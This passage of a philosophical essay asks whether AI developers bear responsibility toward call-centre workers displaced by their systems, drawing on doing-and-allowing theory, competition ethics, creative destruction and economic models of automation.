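In a variation on Feinberg's story, two hikers are heading for an inn with one free room. The first to arrive takes it, and the second spends a miserable night in a barn. The second hiker may well be worse off than the cabin owner, and the first has gained as much as the backpacker did. It would be kind of the first hiker to offer the floor, but he doesn't owe the second compensation, because the room belonged to neither of them. A job that the employer is free to end is more like the inn's room than the cabin owner's furniture.

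One way to defend the comparison is to say that the shipowner had to pay because it had benefited at Vincent's expense, and that the developer owes displaced workers for the same reason. The inn example suggests that benefiting at someone's expense does not create a duty to pay unless that person had a prior right or the benefit comes from something everyone has a claim on, as in the property theories of John Locke and Robert Nozick.

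The second is to create the missing right by law. Since 1965 British employers have had to pay redundancy money to staff with enough years of service, and nobody thinks an employer who pays it has done wrong. Much as in the dock case, the employer may go ahead but has to pay. A legislature could give workers a similar right against developers. But the dock and cabin cases could not justify that law, because the owners in those cases had their right before the storm began. The legislature would need some other argument for putting the cost on developers.

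### When is competition fair to the losers?

Ronald Dworkin, whom Cornell quotes alongside Ripstein, compares people in a market to swimmers in separate lanes. Only one can win, but the winner has not crossed into anyone else's lane. The comparison fits workers poorly, because someone with rent to pay can't stop selling her labour the way a swimmer who hates losing can quit racing, and she loses much more if nobody buys it.

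Cornell borrows a better comparison from Thomas Nagel. Boxers may try to win without any concern for their opponent's success, and the match would be pointless if they didn't. But the rules forbid some punches, the gloves are heavy, and a doctor can stop the fight. Because somebody else has limited the damage, it is easier to accept that boxers may ignore each other's interests. A safety net may do the same in a labour market. John Rawls thought that once society guarantees everyone a decent minimum, it may be "perfectly fair" to let prices determine the rest of people's income. If that is right, the agents can't complain about losing to a machine, but they can complain if their country lets the loss ruin them.

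Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, agrees that competition needs limits but doubts that fairness explains why. He imagines a physics department where two junior professors each have a 50% chance of a permanent job. At first, each gets a job if their own work is good enough, however the other does. The department then switches to offering only one job, which goes to whoever does better. Each still has a 50% chance and the contest is fair, but now every paper one of them publishes makes the other more likely to fail, so each has a strong reason to disregard what happens to a colleague.

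Hussain thinks this is a defect in the scheme even if the two stay friends, and that a labour market can have the same defect. Citizens owe one another a degree of concern about basic things such as liberty, opportunity and income. Where people depend on a job for health care and there are fewer jobs than job seekers, anyone who gets a job makes it harder for somebody else to see a doctor.

This argument concerns competition between people, since nobody owes a language model civic concern or expects any from it. Because of AI, the 400 agents and the 23-year-old who can't find a first job are now applying for the same few vacancies, and each has more reason to hope that the others fail. Hussain would not accept a bigger economy as an excuse. A rule that kept women out of senior posts would still be objectionable if it raised output, and he likewise judges labour markets by how they make citizens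 treat one another.

Kendall, in *The more the merrier*, objects that Hussain reasons from contests between two people. When more people compete, each one's success affects any particular rival less, and Kendall thinks almost full solidarity is possible among around a hundred competitors. This is a serious problem for Hussain's account of a national labour market, where millions compete. Hussain's claim that it makes no difference whether rivals ever meet doesn't quite answer the objection, which is about how many rivals there are. Rawls's simpler argument survives, because an agent who loses her health insurance is no better off if a thousand applicants beat her instead of one.

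Hussain asks the state to limit high-stakes competition for basic goods. It can take those goods out of the competition, for example by providing universal health care, or it can let people compete for them and reduce the stakes with a floor and a ceiling. People could then compete for bigger houses and better holidays but not for essential medical treatment. The same reasoning applies to how a government should design help for the 400. If it pays for 100 retraining places and gives them to the strongest applicants, it sets the agents against one another a second time. If everyone who meets a set standard gets a place, the agents can help one another apply.

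Hussain asks nothing directly of the developer, because his theory judges institutions and not the choices people make within them. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, with whom he contrasts himself, thought that people who believe in equality can't set that belief aside when they decide how much pay to hold out for. By that standard, AI executives who say they want the gains from AI to reach everyone should let this affect how they run their companies as well as what they recommend to governments.

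Even on Hussain's narrower view, the developer's position depends on where it sells. Suppose it supplies the same system to a call centre in Copenhagen and another in Ohio, and each lays off 400 people. The Danish agents keep their public health care, while the Americans may lose their insurance along with their pay. The developer has done the same thing in both places, but it can say much more confidently that the Danish agents lost their jobs on acceptable terms. It can't build Ohio a health system, and if it refused to sell there, a rival probably would. But it can support the taxes and benefits that would make the terms acceptable, or at least not lobby against them. A company that spends money to keep the safety net thin can hardly appeal to fair competition to defend the harm to the workers it displaces.

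Someone may also have a duty to help the 400 in the meantime. Answering a reader's question about technology that makes workers obsolete, the philosopher Taliaferro (2013) suggested that a manufacturer whose machines put a thousand people out of work may have some duty to see that they can train for other jobs. He doesn't explain why the duty would fall on the manufacturer, but one reason is that it is on site and knows who the workers are. In the Ohio case, this applies to the call centre, which has the agents' names and addresses, whereas the developer may not know that they have been dismissed.

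## Do developers displace workers, or only make displacement possible?

Many people would say the call centre displaced the 400 agents, and the developer only sold something that made it possible. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over how much this sort of difference matters, although most of their examples are about killing.

### Doing, allowing and enabling

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that harming people is harder to justify than letting harm come to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from Frances Kamm. You are driving five people to hospital for a drug they need to survive, and one man is blocking the road. Most people think you may not run him over, even though the five will die if you don't.

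James Rachels attacked the doctrine with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Few people think Jones behaved any better. Warren Quinn replied that the doctrine is about how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. Quinn's version is the useful one here because the dispute about developers is largely over whether the benefits of cheaper services can justify what happens to the agents.

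We need a way to tell doing harm from allowing it, and Woollard (2024) surveys several attempts in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*. Philippa Foot described harm as the result of a sequence of events. Someone can start the sequence, keep it going when it would have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or stand by. Foot thought that people who start or sustain a sequence do harm, while people who remove a barrier, which she called enabling, or stand by merely allow it. She explained the moral difference by arguing that our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to other people's help.

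Quinn asked whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. His defence of the doctrine starts from the idea that people's bodies belong to them. He argued that if others were allowed to injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Fiona Woollard adds that duties to help can also intrude on people, because they require people to use their bodies and belongings for someone else's needs. She thinks that for those things to be really ours, we need both protection from harm and some freedom not to help.

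These philosophers disagree most about enabling. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper, though he only removed a barrier. Now suppose you phone your accountant to cancel a payment that would have saved lives in a poor village. You too have removed a barrier, but you seem only to have let people die. Jeff McMahan explains the difference by asking who provided the protection, whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it is already working. The enemy removed a net that someone else had already put in place, whereas you withheld your own money before it had reached anyone.

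Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put all such cases in a category between doing and allowing harm, which they call enabling. People who enable harm have done something, but no complete causal process connects what they did to the harm. Barry and Øverland think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Matthew Hanser also treats these cases as a separate category, but thinks they are normally no worse than allowing harm. He thinks they are worse when the person who takes away what the victims need does not own it.

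### Who did what to the 400 agents

The call centre's managers seem to do the harm, since they send the letters that end the agents' pay. Quinn would agree, because sending a letter is an action. But on McMahan's test, even the employer may merely allow the agents to become poorer. The call centre provides the wages and has to keep providing them every month, so ending them looks rather like cancelling the payment to the village.

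That is an odd thing to say about an employer, partly because wages are not a gift. But the distinction between causing and allowing harm matters less here than it might seem, since allowing harm is sometimes inexcusable. Parents who stop feeding their children merely allow them to starve, but this is so bad because the children depend on them. The agents also depend on the call centre, though less. So even if the call centre only allowed the harm, it could still owe the agents notice, severance pay or help finding work.

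The developer's role fits the category of enabling fairly well. The call centre's need for people to answer its phones gave the agents some protection against dismissal. The developer and the vendor removed that need, but their actions affected the agents only through the managers' decision. The protection also did not belong to the agents, because they had no right to remain needed by the call centre. For Hanser, that makes the developer's conduct much less serious than the enemy's theft of the net.

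If the developer enables harm, then on Barry and Øverland's ordering it should sacrifice something to avoid the harm, though less than someone who does harm directly. They were writing about global poverty and about avoiding harm, so applying the ordering to compensation takes a further step. The step is natural, because it would be odd if a company had to make an effort to avoid contributing to a loss but had no more reason than a stranger to help once the loss had happened.

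The vendor also enables the layoffs, and it usually knows more than the developer, since it may have helped the managers work out how many agents they could do without.

A developer that sells access to its AI model typically runs it on computers that it owns or rents, so it takes part in answering a call centre's phones every day. If it withdrew the service, the call centre would need people again, at least until it found another supplier. By contrast, a company that sold the call centre a telephone switchboard in 1930 could have gone bankrupt the next day without affecting the operators who had lost their jobs. The AI developer therefore has more control than the switchboard maker had, and so more opportunity to do something for the agents. Foot counted sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, and someone might use her account to argue that the developer does harm for as long as the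 service runs. The argument is not very convincing, since the developer is sustaining the phone service, and the agents had already lost their jobs.

In a related case described by Jason Hanna, someone poisons a teapot in the morning, regrets it by the afternoon, and can then either warn the person about to drink the tea or rescue five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks he must warn the drinker, even though one should normally save five people rather than one, because having started the harm gives him a special reason to stop it. A developer has done nothing like poisoning a teapot, but if it learns that a customer is about to dismiss 400 people because of its product, it has a reason to help them that an equally rich company with no part in the matter lacks.

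### The employer's choice

The best argument that developers only make displacement possible is that managers freely choose to replace workers. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), held that we generally trace a harm back to the last free, deliberate and informed act that led to it, and no further. If a man murders his neighbour with an axe, the shopkeeper who sold it to him did not kill the neighbour, even though the neighbour would be alive if the shop had been closed.

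The managers could have kept their staff and shortened the queues. Danish employers who adopted chatbots mostly gave people different tasks. If the same product leads to layoffs at one company and none at another, the managers' decisions must explain the difference.

The argument also avoids holding the makers of spreadsheets, headsets and cloud storage responsible for layoffs. Nearly every tool that saves labour makes it possible to employ fewer people, so if enabling layoffs made a supplier responsible for them, nearly every supplier would owe money to displaced workers. Such a theory would be hard to apply and would probably discourage useful inventions.

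But the managers' freedom depends on what their competitors do. Suppose three rival call centres buy the same system, cut their prices by a third and start winning contracts. The managers can now keep the 400 agents only by losing money, and the company may soon fail if they do. Hart and Honoré did not treat an act under heavy pressure as fully voluntary, so they would be less willing to trace the cause of the layoffs no further than the managers. And much of the pressure comes from the developer, which sold the system to the rivals. The more widely a developer sells, the less convincingly it can say that each customer's layoffs were that customer's free choice. This argument does not apply to the first call centre to buy the system, or to a monopoly with comfortable profits.

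### How AI experts divide responsibility

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 24 risks, one was "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which covers the automation of jobs, and 66 experts claimed expertise on it.

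For each risk, they rated seven kinds of organisation or person from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Companies that build general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. People affected by AI without necessarily using it, a group that includes employees, mostly scored 2 or 3.

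These ratings support developers' critics less than they appear to. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of how far someone ought to take the lead on a risk, how much skill and money they have to deal with it, and how much they contribute to the harm. An expert could therefore give a developer a 5 largely because it is rich and competent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask about these three elements separately.

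Many of the experts' reasons for looking to developers also have little to do with jobs. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals spread false stories but the platforms are best placed to stop them. The comparison makes sense for weapons or fraud, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and every product built on the model benefits. There is no equivalent fix for displacement. A model that answers calls accurately and politely is working as intended, and the better it works, the fewer agents the call centre needs. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that a group of risks that includes unemployment comes largely from how markets work, so the remedies lie more with competition policy and labour protections than with developers' safety teams.

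One expert rejected the idea that developers are responsible for lost jobs. This person wrote that nobody should hold solar cell makers responsible for the loss of coal mining jobs, because looking after the miners is up to the mine owners, the unions or the government. In the same way, the expert argued, protecting call centre workers is up to the call centres that adopt chatbots, not the companies that make them. The researchers chose which comments to publish partly because each reflected a pattern across several experts, so others probably held similar views.

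The comparison with coal is imperfect. A solar cell maker competes with the mine for customers, while a chatbot maker sells to the employer and may help it do without its workers. Solar companies also don't tell mine owners how many miners their panels will replace. The comparison understates the employer's part too, since a mine that closes because of solar power may have no money left to pay its miners, while a call centre that has just cut its payroll has the savings.

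Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle disagreements of this kind, because the disagreements depend on how much weight people give to the immediate cause of a harm compared with its more distant causes. The study is good evidence that AI experts expect a great deal of developers in general, but much weaker evidence that they expect developers to look after displaced workers.

### Sales pitches, forecasts and aims

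A developer can make it harder to point to the employer's choice, most simply by selling its product as a replacement for staff. A shop that sells an axe later used in a murder is innocent partly because people buy axes to chop wood. If the shop advertised its axes as ideal for murder, the customer's free choice would not excuse it. Layoffs are nothing like murder, but similar reasoning applies. A developer that tells call centres its model will let them dismiss 40% of their agents has recommended the dismissals it later attributes to the managers.

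Developers also differ in how much they foresee. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, but most of the five years remained. In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, Robusto (2025) found that leading developers expected systems that could beat humans at virtually all tasks as early as 2027, while most economists expected the labour market to cope, as it had with earlier technologies.

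A company that publishes such forecasts can hardly claim later that it did not foresee job losses. Yet it would be perverse to hold Amodei more responsible than a competitor who expected the same thing and kept quiet. He also said that companies making the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and his warning benefits the public. Miller's test for outcome responsibility avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, not on what a company admits to expecting. By that standard, the mass unemployment Amodei described was open to dispute in 2025, but it was clear that selling a call-answering system to a call centre that wanted to cut costs would displace workers.

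Many philosophers think it matters morally whether you intend a harm or merely foresee it. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm is harder to justify if you intend it, either as your goal or as a means to it. The usual example compares two pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians living nearby will die. The other bombs the civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Even if the same number die, many people think only the first pilot's act could be justified.

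A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model usually foresees layoffs without intending them, because its plan doesn't depend on anyone losing a job. If the call centre had kept all 400 agents and used the system to answer calls at night, the developer would still have been paid.

A developer that sells on payroll savings is in a different position. The call centre saves money by no longer paying its agents, so the plan requires them to lose their wages. It does not require them to suffer, and it would work just as well if all 400 found better jobs the next morning. The dismissals are therefore part of the plan, though any hardship is still a by-product. Quinn, who also wrote about double effect, distinguished harming people in order to use them from harming them because they are in the way, which he thought somewhat easier to justify. The agents' case is of the second kind, because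 the plan removes them as an expense.

Mechanize, an American start-up, has stated its intentions more openly than any of the large developers. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) notes that the company exists to bring about "the full automation of the economy". It makes simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise jobs, and when it launched in 2025 it measured its potential market by the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. Because Mechanize sells to AI developers, it is a step further from any particular layoff than they are. Yet it plainly wants machines to do the work people are now paid for, whereas Google could say that it only wants to sell a useful model.

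Mechanize's founders would say they don't intend any harm, since they expect people to be better off once machines do the work. If they are right, they are more like surgeons than like the second pilot. But surgeons need good grounds for expecting their patients to recover. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to an essay by the company, Keller points out that the essay spends about a paragraph and a half on why the automated world would be good, and offers no evidence. Keller makes this criticism despite largely agreeing with Mechanize that technology shapes societies.

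### "Someone else would build it"

That essay, *The future of AI is already written* (2025), defends the company in a different way. According to the essay, choices about innovation, such as whether to build agents that do whole jobs or tools that help people do them, are mostly an illusion, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed where technology is going. Part of its evidence is that different people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time. If whole-job agents are coming anyway, a company that refuses to build them does not protect any workers by refusing.

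The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued in a policy memo, which MIT Sloan summarised, that generative AI is currently on a path that favours automation, but that this path is not inevitable. They argued that society could steer the technology towards tools that make workers more skilled. Drago, who co-founded an AI company, also thinks that people can influence which technologies arrive first.

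Even if Mechanize is right that automation is bound to come, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2035 matters to people who have to pay rent. If the 400 agents earn $40,000 each, one more year in their jobs is worth $16 million in wages to them, less whatever they would have earned elsewhere. The company can take credit for the benefits of automation only if its work brings automation forward, in which case it also makes a difference to the people who lose their jobs sooner.

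The claim that the displacement would have happened anyway is more plausible for a single developer selling a model much like its competitors'. Several companies could have supplied the call centre within weeks. That leaves the question of whether being replaceable excuses the developer.

Some theories of doing and allowing seem to imply that developers only allow displacement if someone else would have built the same systems. On one such theory, you merely allow a harm if it would have happened without you. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. By this test Franz merely allowed the prisoner to die, which is absurd, and the fact that Hans would have replaced him does nothing to reduce Franz's guilt.

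Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but if that were a good excuse, nobody would have wronged him. Suppose four developers sell models that could run the call centre's phones. Each can say that the agents would have lost their jobs even without its model, but the four can't say this about all their models together.

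However, Franz and the gunmen were doing something wrong to begin with. Their examples show that being replaceable does not excuse a wrong. A developer that lied about what its model could do therefore could not excuse itself by pointing out that a rival would have told the same lie. But selling an honestly described product to a call centre probably isn't wrong, so a developer that does only that hardly needs an excuse.

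Replaceability does matter to compensation. If another model would have replaced the agents in the same month, the developer that made the sale left them no worse off, and a claim against it alone would be weak. A claim against the four developers jointly would not have this problem, because the agents would still be at work if none of the four had offered a model. That is a reason to prefer a charge on the whole industry to lawsuits against whichever company won the contract.

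### One researcher's share

The researcher who worked on regional accents is more replaceable than her employer. If she resigns, the company will hire someone else, and the model may understand Glaswegian a few weeks later than planned. She also contributed only a small part of the system.

Jonathan Glover examined both excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). To test the second, he imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. Before the next raid the bandits begin to have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover thought it absurd that spreading out the harm could make it disappear, and he held each bandit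 responsible for a hundredth of it.

By the same arithmetic, the researcher's share is small but not zero. American studies of displaced workers suggest that the agents' combined losses could be around $22 million. If the developer's share were a tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, and it had 2,000 employees, each employee's share would be about $1,100. Unlike the bandits, the researcher has also contributed to something many people find useful, including callers whom the old system could not understand.

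The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs a job, can have one in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Anyone who looks only at results will tell George to accept. Williams objected that George's own commitments would then count for nothing in what he does with his life.

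The accent researcher could use Williams's argument if she believed that putting people out of work was wrong. Few of her colleagues would agree, and the case for that belief is much weaker than the case against biological weapons. A researcher who sees displacement as a harm but not a wrong has no strong reason to resign over it. She has more reason to object if the sales team is promising accuracy that she knows the model lacks. She may not be replaceable then, because she could be the only person who has both seen the test results and heard the sales pitch.

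"Someone else would have done it" is a much worse excuse for a head of research than for a new recruit. Senior people decide whether to train a model to handle whole calls alone or to prompt a human agent during the call, which is the choice Acemoglu and his colleagues want companies to take seriously. There are far fewer of them than junior staff, and different people in their positions might well choose differently.

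## Does creative destruction justify the losses?

A developer can defend the result without claiming that a rival would have built the same system. Economies grow when better ways of working replace worse ones, and the 400 agents live far better than their great-grandparents did because earlier generations let ploughmen, lamplighters and typists be replaced.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter named the process "creative destruction" in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Economists of the time mostly studied price competition between firms selling similar goods. Schumpeter thought the competition that matters comes from new goods, new methods and new ways of organising a business, which threaten a firm's existence as well as its profit margin. A stagecoach company, for example, had more to fear from the railway than from a cheaper stagecoach. He thought the process greatly benefited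 ordinary people in the long run. Queens had always had silk stockings, but capitalism made them affordable for factory girls.

Schumpeter didn't think the losers from creative destruction should fend for themselves. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he wrote that the real tragedy was unemployment in a society that couldn't provide properly for the unemployed without holding back growth, and he expected growth to make that provision affordable.

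Other people draw a harsher conclusion from his idea. They rarely spell out the reasoning, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Letting new products and methods drive out old ones makes nearly everyone much richer over time.
2. No society can have these gains unless some people lose their jobs.
3. People who share in the gains from such a practice can't complain when it goes against them.

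So the 400 agents have no complaint, and nobody owes them anything.

### Huemer's case for destroying jobs

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends the claim about growth in *In Praise of Job Destruction*. His only worry about AI is that it might not be good enough to destroy many jobs. More than 90% of people farmed in the Middle Ages and fewer than 5% do now, and the rest found other things to do. Huemer thinks people fear machines because they imagine there is a fixed amount of work. He thinks it is closer to the truth to say that the number of workers is fixed and output rises, because there is practically no limit to what people will consume.

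Huemer borrows an example from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. A child breaks a shopkeeper's window, and onlookers console themselves that the glazier will get some work. But if the window hadn't been broken, the shopkeeper would have spent the money on something else, such as a book, and would have had both. Huemer thinks people who object to a machine because it saves labour make the same mistake as the onlookers.

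Huemer explains the lack of mass unemployment by Say's Law, the principle that supply creates demand. People produce things to get other things, so a more productive economy can also buy more, including more of whatever work people still do. He accepts that demand can fall short if people hoard money while prices and wages adjust slowly, but he considers such effects small and brief. He would be delighted if AI replaced every job, since that could happen only once machines had satisfied every desire that labour now serves.

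That last step is too quick. Suppose a system answers calls for $3 an hour, and computing power is too scarce to satisfy every human want. Even so, nobody would pay a human agent much more than $3 an hour to answer a phone. She could look for work at which machines have less of an advantage, but it might not pay the rent. Huemer also argues that if Elon Musk and Sam Altman kept all the proceeds of their robots, everyone else could go on trading with one another as before. But they would still need land and energy, and the owners of the robots might outbid them for both.

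Huemer concedes that some people may end up worse off, possibly permanently, especially when a new technology affects a single industry. He defends the technology in his essay but does not claim that nobody should help these people.

### Profitable inventions that add little

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr, turned Schumpeter's idea into mathematics in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their model, firms pay for research to try to make the next improvement to a product. The firm that succeeds takes over the market and earns a monopoly profit until another firm improves on its work. Each improvement raises productivity by the same proportion, so the economy grows faster when firms do more research.

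Left to themselves, firms may do too little research. Innovators can't charge buyers for the full value of an invention, and later innovators build on it without paying. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations. But firms may also do too much research, because part of what a successful innovator gains is profit that the previous leader was already earning. Aghion and Howitt call this the business-stealing effect.

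Suppose one developer earns $50 million a year from the leading call-answering model. A rival spends $30 million on a slightly better one, worth an extra $5 million a year to users, and takes the whole market at the old price. The rival makes a $20 million profit in its first year, but society needs six years of the $5 million gain to recover the $30 million. In the economic model, research is most likely to be excessive when each improvement is small.

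In Aghion and Howitt's model, the previous market leader loses. Workers in the model move straight into other jobs, so it leaves out what displaced call-centre agents lose. But employers can also profit from a change that adds very little. If an agent costs $20 an hour and a system costs $19, the call centre gains $1 an hour by switching, while the agent loses her whole wage until she finds another job.

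Taxes can make wasteful automation more attractive. The effective US tax rate is 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), which draws on work by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. If we treat each rate as a share of what the employer pays, a worker who takes home $80 costs about $107, while software that costs $90 to supply costs about $95. The employer picks the software, even though it uses more resources. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that American companies have automated work in which machines had little or no advantage over people. Economic growth doesn't help justify displacement of that kind.

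### Who gets the gains, and when

Even large gains can take a long time to reach workers. Huemer's graph of English wages climbs steeply after the industrial revolution. But the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, so most of the wage gains came too late to help a weaver who lost his trade in 1800.

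Politics also affects who benefits. Huemer points to rising US median wages since 1979. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* puts more weight on how slowly most workers' wages have grown. It attributes this to policies that strengthened employers at workers' expense, and gives technology little role. If the institute is right, better technology does not raise pay unless workers can bargain for a share of the gains.

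David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, believed for years that machinery benefited every class. In the third edition (1821) of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he added a chapter saying he had been wrong about the workers. Ricardo imagined a businessman who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 on wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000. The businessman takes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages.

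One year the owner has half of his workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the others produce £7,500 worth of food and other necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages. From then on, a smaller workforce using the machine produces £7,500 a year, enough to cover the same £5,500 in wages and £2,000 in profit. The owner is no poorer, but the money available for workers has fallen by more than half.

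Ricardo's example assumes that employers pay wages out of last year's output, whereas a modern company can borrow. But his general point, that an owner's income can hold up while the workers' income falls, does not depend on the details. He concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was not founded on "prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machinery. He thought that inventions usually arrive gradually, and that cheaper goods help owners save more and eventually hire more people. He also thought that a country that held machines back would drive its capital abroad, where it would not employ the country's own workers.

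Some economists argued that a machine frees enough capital to employ the workers it displaces. Marx, in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), tested this on an imaginary carpet factory that spends £3,000 a year on raw materials and £3,000 on 100 workers. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery, which leaves no money to hire anyone else. If the machinery had cost £1,000, the remaining £500 would have paid for about 16 workers, or fewer once the owner had bought materials for them to work on. Building the machine creates jobs, but its price has to cover materials and the builder's profit as well as wages, and nobody needs to replace it until it wears out.

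Marx accepted that machines can create work in other industries. For example, cheap machine-spun yarn kept hand-loom weavers so busy that their earnings rose and more people entered the trade, until the power loom overwhelmed all 800,000 weavers. His better argument is that the new jobs go to other people. New recruits enter every industry each year and fill the vacancies, while displaced workers who know only one narrow trade compete for the worst-paid jobs. In the 1861 census, he found only 94,145 people in England and Wales working in five new industries, including railways and telegraphs, compared with more than 1.2 million working as servants.

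Marx thought that most of the original victims starved, which is not what happens to displaced workers in rich countries now. The rest of his account fits what happened to AT&T's telephone operators. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) models how the labour market adjusts to automation and finds that the long-run adjustment comes partly from young people choosing different first jobs, which spreads the gains more evenly. That helps a 23-year-old looking for a first job, but a 50-year-old agent can't go back and choose a different one.

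### Gains that could compensate the losers

A change meets the economist Vilfredo Pareto's standard for an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any new technology does. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now called the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay.

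Suppose the call centre, its clients and its callers gain $30 million from the new system, and the 400 agents lose $22 million. The change passes Kaldor's test because the winners could hand over $22 million and still keep $8 million. It passes even if the agents get nothing. Kaldor thought that whether losers should receive compensation was a political question on which economists, as economists, could hardly give an opinion.

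The economist Amartya Sen objected that testing whether the winners could compensate the losers is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, nobody loses and the change already meets Pareto's standard. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have paid.

Hicks offered them the argument that a society that regularly adopts changes of this kind will probably make almost everyone better off after a long enough time, because people who lose from one change gain from many others. This is also the most plausible defence of the claim that losers can't complain. It works well for small losses that fall more or less at random, such as a shop having a bad year after a new road opens elsewhere. It works less well for someone who loses more than a year's earnings at once. Bad luck also doesn't always even out. For example, a bank clerk whose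 branch closed in 2015 may have retrained as a call centre agent and be among the 400.

### When a lost job is also a waste

Economists have a standard reason for treating displacement differently from pollution. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines an externality as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. A factory that dirties its neighbours' washing ignores the cost of washing it again, and so makes too much smoke. But losses that reach people only through a change in prices or wages are called pecuniary externalities, a distinction that goes back to Jacob Viner in 1931. When a second school opened in Gloucester, parents saved every penny that the masters lost in fees.

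The same calculation applies to a call-centre agent who costs $20 an hour when a system would cost $10. If she can find other work worth $16 an hour, she loses $4, the call centre gains $10, and society is $6 richer. Faivre and Cen accept that substituting machines for labour is not an externality in itself, although they think widespread displacement can have wider costs, such as lower payroll tax revenue and more people who need benefits.

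To call an effect pecuniary is to claim that the market has not wasted anything, and that claim can be wrong. Even when it is right, the agent has still lost $4, and whether anyone should compensate her is a separate question.

Suppose she can't find another job, and her time at home is worth $5 an hour to her. She loses $15 an hour, the call centre still gains only $10, and society is $5 poorer. Her wage was higher than the cost to society of having her answer phones. In principle she could keep the job by offering to work for $9 an hour, but minimum wage laws often rule that out.

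Missing insurance can also make displacement wasteful. Nobody sells a policy that pays out when an occupation disappears, and banks rarely lend against wages from a job the borrower hasn't found yet. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model this problem in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). Their displaced workers need time to move to new work and can't borrow enough in the meantime, so they cut their spending when money matters most to them. Firms in the model ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that even a government that cared only about efficiency, not inequality, would slow automation.

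### The layoff trap

Displacement can also cause waste by weakening demand. Falk and Tsoukalas model this in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which Faivre and Cen cite in their discussion of AI taxes. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off destroys some demand. If N equal firms share a market, each loses only 1/N of the demand that its own layoffs destroy.

Suppose there are seven firms, and a task costs $100 in wages or $70 if AI does it, so automating it saves $30. Workers spend half of their income on what the seven firms sell, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore leaves workers with $70 less, which cuts their spending on the firms' products by $35, or $5 per firm.

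If one of the seven firms automates the task, it saves $30 and every firm loses $5, so the firm that automates is $25 ahead. If all seven automate, each saves $30 but loses $35, which leaves it $5 worse off than if they had all kept their workers. But a firm that holds out while the other six automate loses $30 and saves nothing. Each firm is better off automating, whatever the others do. They could promise one another to stop, but each would gain by breaking the promise. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss to save $30, so it would leave the task to a person.

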